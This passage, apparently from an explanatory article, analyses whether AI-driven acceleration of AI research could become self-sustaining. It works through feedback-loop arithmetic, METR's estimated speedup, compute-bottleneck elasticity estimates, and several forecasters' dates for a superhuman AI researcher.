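A feedback loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress, as long as staff and compute keep growing. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would raise the index by 8 points a year, and each point gained makes research productive enough to add another half a point. The first 8 points lead to 4 more, then 2, then 1, and so on. The total approaches 16 points a year, twice the pace without the loop.

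A loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the product in the condition above. The pace doubles at s = 0.5 and grows without limit only if s reaches 1. With a gain of 9% per point, s is a little under 0.6, which would eventually make progress more than twice as fast. The economists' estimate therefore implies a speedup of about the size METR found, although the effect takes time to build up, and a doubling within a year may require a stronger loop.

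If the company stops hiring and buying chips, the outside push of 8 points disappears. Earlier gains still lead to later ones, but each is smaller than the last, and progress slows. Hiring and chip buying haven't stopped yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year, staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. METR found that faster compute growth didn't cause the acceleration, which means that compute grew no faster than needed to sustain the old pace. Progress may still depend on that growth.

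METR's assessment suggests that the loop has become stronger since the period the economists studied. The 9% gain per index point is an average over 16 points, and the first of those points probably helped research much less than the last. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12 times. If uplift rose from 4 to 12 times, the most recent gains per point would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the newest models are less than about 7 index points ahead of Opus 4.8. But labour is only one part of research effort. If it accounts for half, tripling it raises total effort by only 73%, and the lead would have to be less than about 3.5 points.

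Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the loop and concludes that better models add much more research labour than he had thought. Extra labour also seems to raise total research effort more than he expected, since progress roughly doubled before any shortage of compute stopped it. The effect of research effort on capabilities looks only slightly stronger. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise their view of this last link the most, because something else must then have made progress easier. Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

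### Whether compute holds research back

The second of those links, from labour to research effort, depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. The percentage change in chips per employee for a 1% change in relative prices is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

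Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour while compute stays fixed. Research effort then grows as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Below 1, effort approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting effort.

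Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they compared labour with total research compute. They then measured compute by how many experiments close to the size of the largest models it could run, since a finding from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. That gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate makes a software-only explosion possible, while the second nearly rules it out unless ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

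The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu set each company's research compute at a third of its training compute because that was the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for large experiments badly wrong.

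Cotra works backwards from METR's result instead. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to advance two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute are equally important and σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, Cotra estimates that the labour uplift needed by now is about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match is weak support for either.

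METR's choice of data affects whether its results are evidence against a severe compute bottleneck. Suppose algorithms normally provide half of all progress. If AI raises the overall pace to 1.7 times the old rate, as in METR's headline estimate, algorithms must advance 2.4 times as fast as before, which is above the ceiling for σ = 0.5. If AI raises the pace to only 1.3 times the old rate, as in the estimate that includes all developers, algorithms must advance 1.6 times as fast, which is below the ceiling. Only the headline estimate is therefore good evidence against a severe bottleneck.

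Progress in algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and co-authors that the efficiency of the main training run grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies stopped enlarging their runs, better algorithms might help less. The economists also suggest that companies may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because their runs kept growing. If so, companies might find more algorithms that work at a fixed size once their runs stopped growing.

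Public estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are also uncertain. If they overstate compute by a growing margin, some of the gains attributed to compute came from algorithms. The return to research would then be higher than the economists assumed, and the threshold would be lower.

Even then, compute could limit research, because a company may need to use an enormous amount of it on experiments before finding a way to train its final model with much less. A shortage of chips would then slow the search for better algorithms, even if those algorithms reduced the compute needed for training. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A bottleneck that appears only after AI labour has grown another tenfold also might not show up in 2026 data.

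### What forecasters conclude

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The largest single reason for the change was METR's assessment, from which they derive a 1.7-times speedup due to AI.

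They reach their dates by several methods. Some extend a trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, while others extend staff reports or Anthropic's record of how much of its work AI does. Each method relies on a different part of the evidence, and so on different kinds of self-improvement:

| Forecast | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | What has to continue |
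|---|---|---|
| Trend in research taste | July to September 2027 | Retraining has to keep improving models' judgement |
| Trend in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Agentic workflows, and the tools agents build, have to keep saving researchers time |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Agentic workflows have to take over the remaining research tasks |
| Trend in uplift per index point | July to December 2027 | Each retrained model has to help research more than the last one did |
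| The group's full model, fitted to an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 | Retraining has to pass AI's research gains on to successors quickly |

Developers use feedback-driven fine-tuning as one stage of retraining, so it has no row of its own. It matters most for research taste, which is hard to train with automatic checks.

The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods use either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so an error in those would shift several dates. The full model's date needs particular caution. In August, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November. To get the new date, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. If the model's structure is wrong, those few futures may match for the wrong reasons. The group couldn't reach a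 firm conclusion about why the model had failed. When the group also required the futures to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines algorithms and training compute, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. One company had already doubled its pace by October 2026 if METR's central estimate is right, though Greenblatt's prediction was about correct if the lower estimate of 1.3 is right instead.

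Cotra goes further than the AI Futures Project, saying that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends almost entirely on retraining, because each successor has to speed up work on the next one by more than its predecessor did. Better scaffolds and more retries could help a laboratory get more out of each model. But they could sustain the trend by themselves only if a single model's improvements kept growing without new weights, and experiments with self-rewriting agents show no sign of that.

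Those who expect bottlenecks tend to doubt particular links. Cunningham and colleagues note that when AI optimises algorithms on its own, the easy improvements may soon run out. This would limit agents that rewrite code against a fixed score, such as AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, before it limited research that opens up new approaches. A shortage of good data would mainly affect fine-tuning and the other training stages, although AI may help create new practice tasks. Slower growth in compute would affect retraining most, and its causes might be political as well as economic. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

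Davidson thinks an explosion "could go either way" and is less confident that one will happen than the AI Futures Project is. But he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the loop stays below the threshold.
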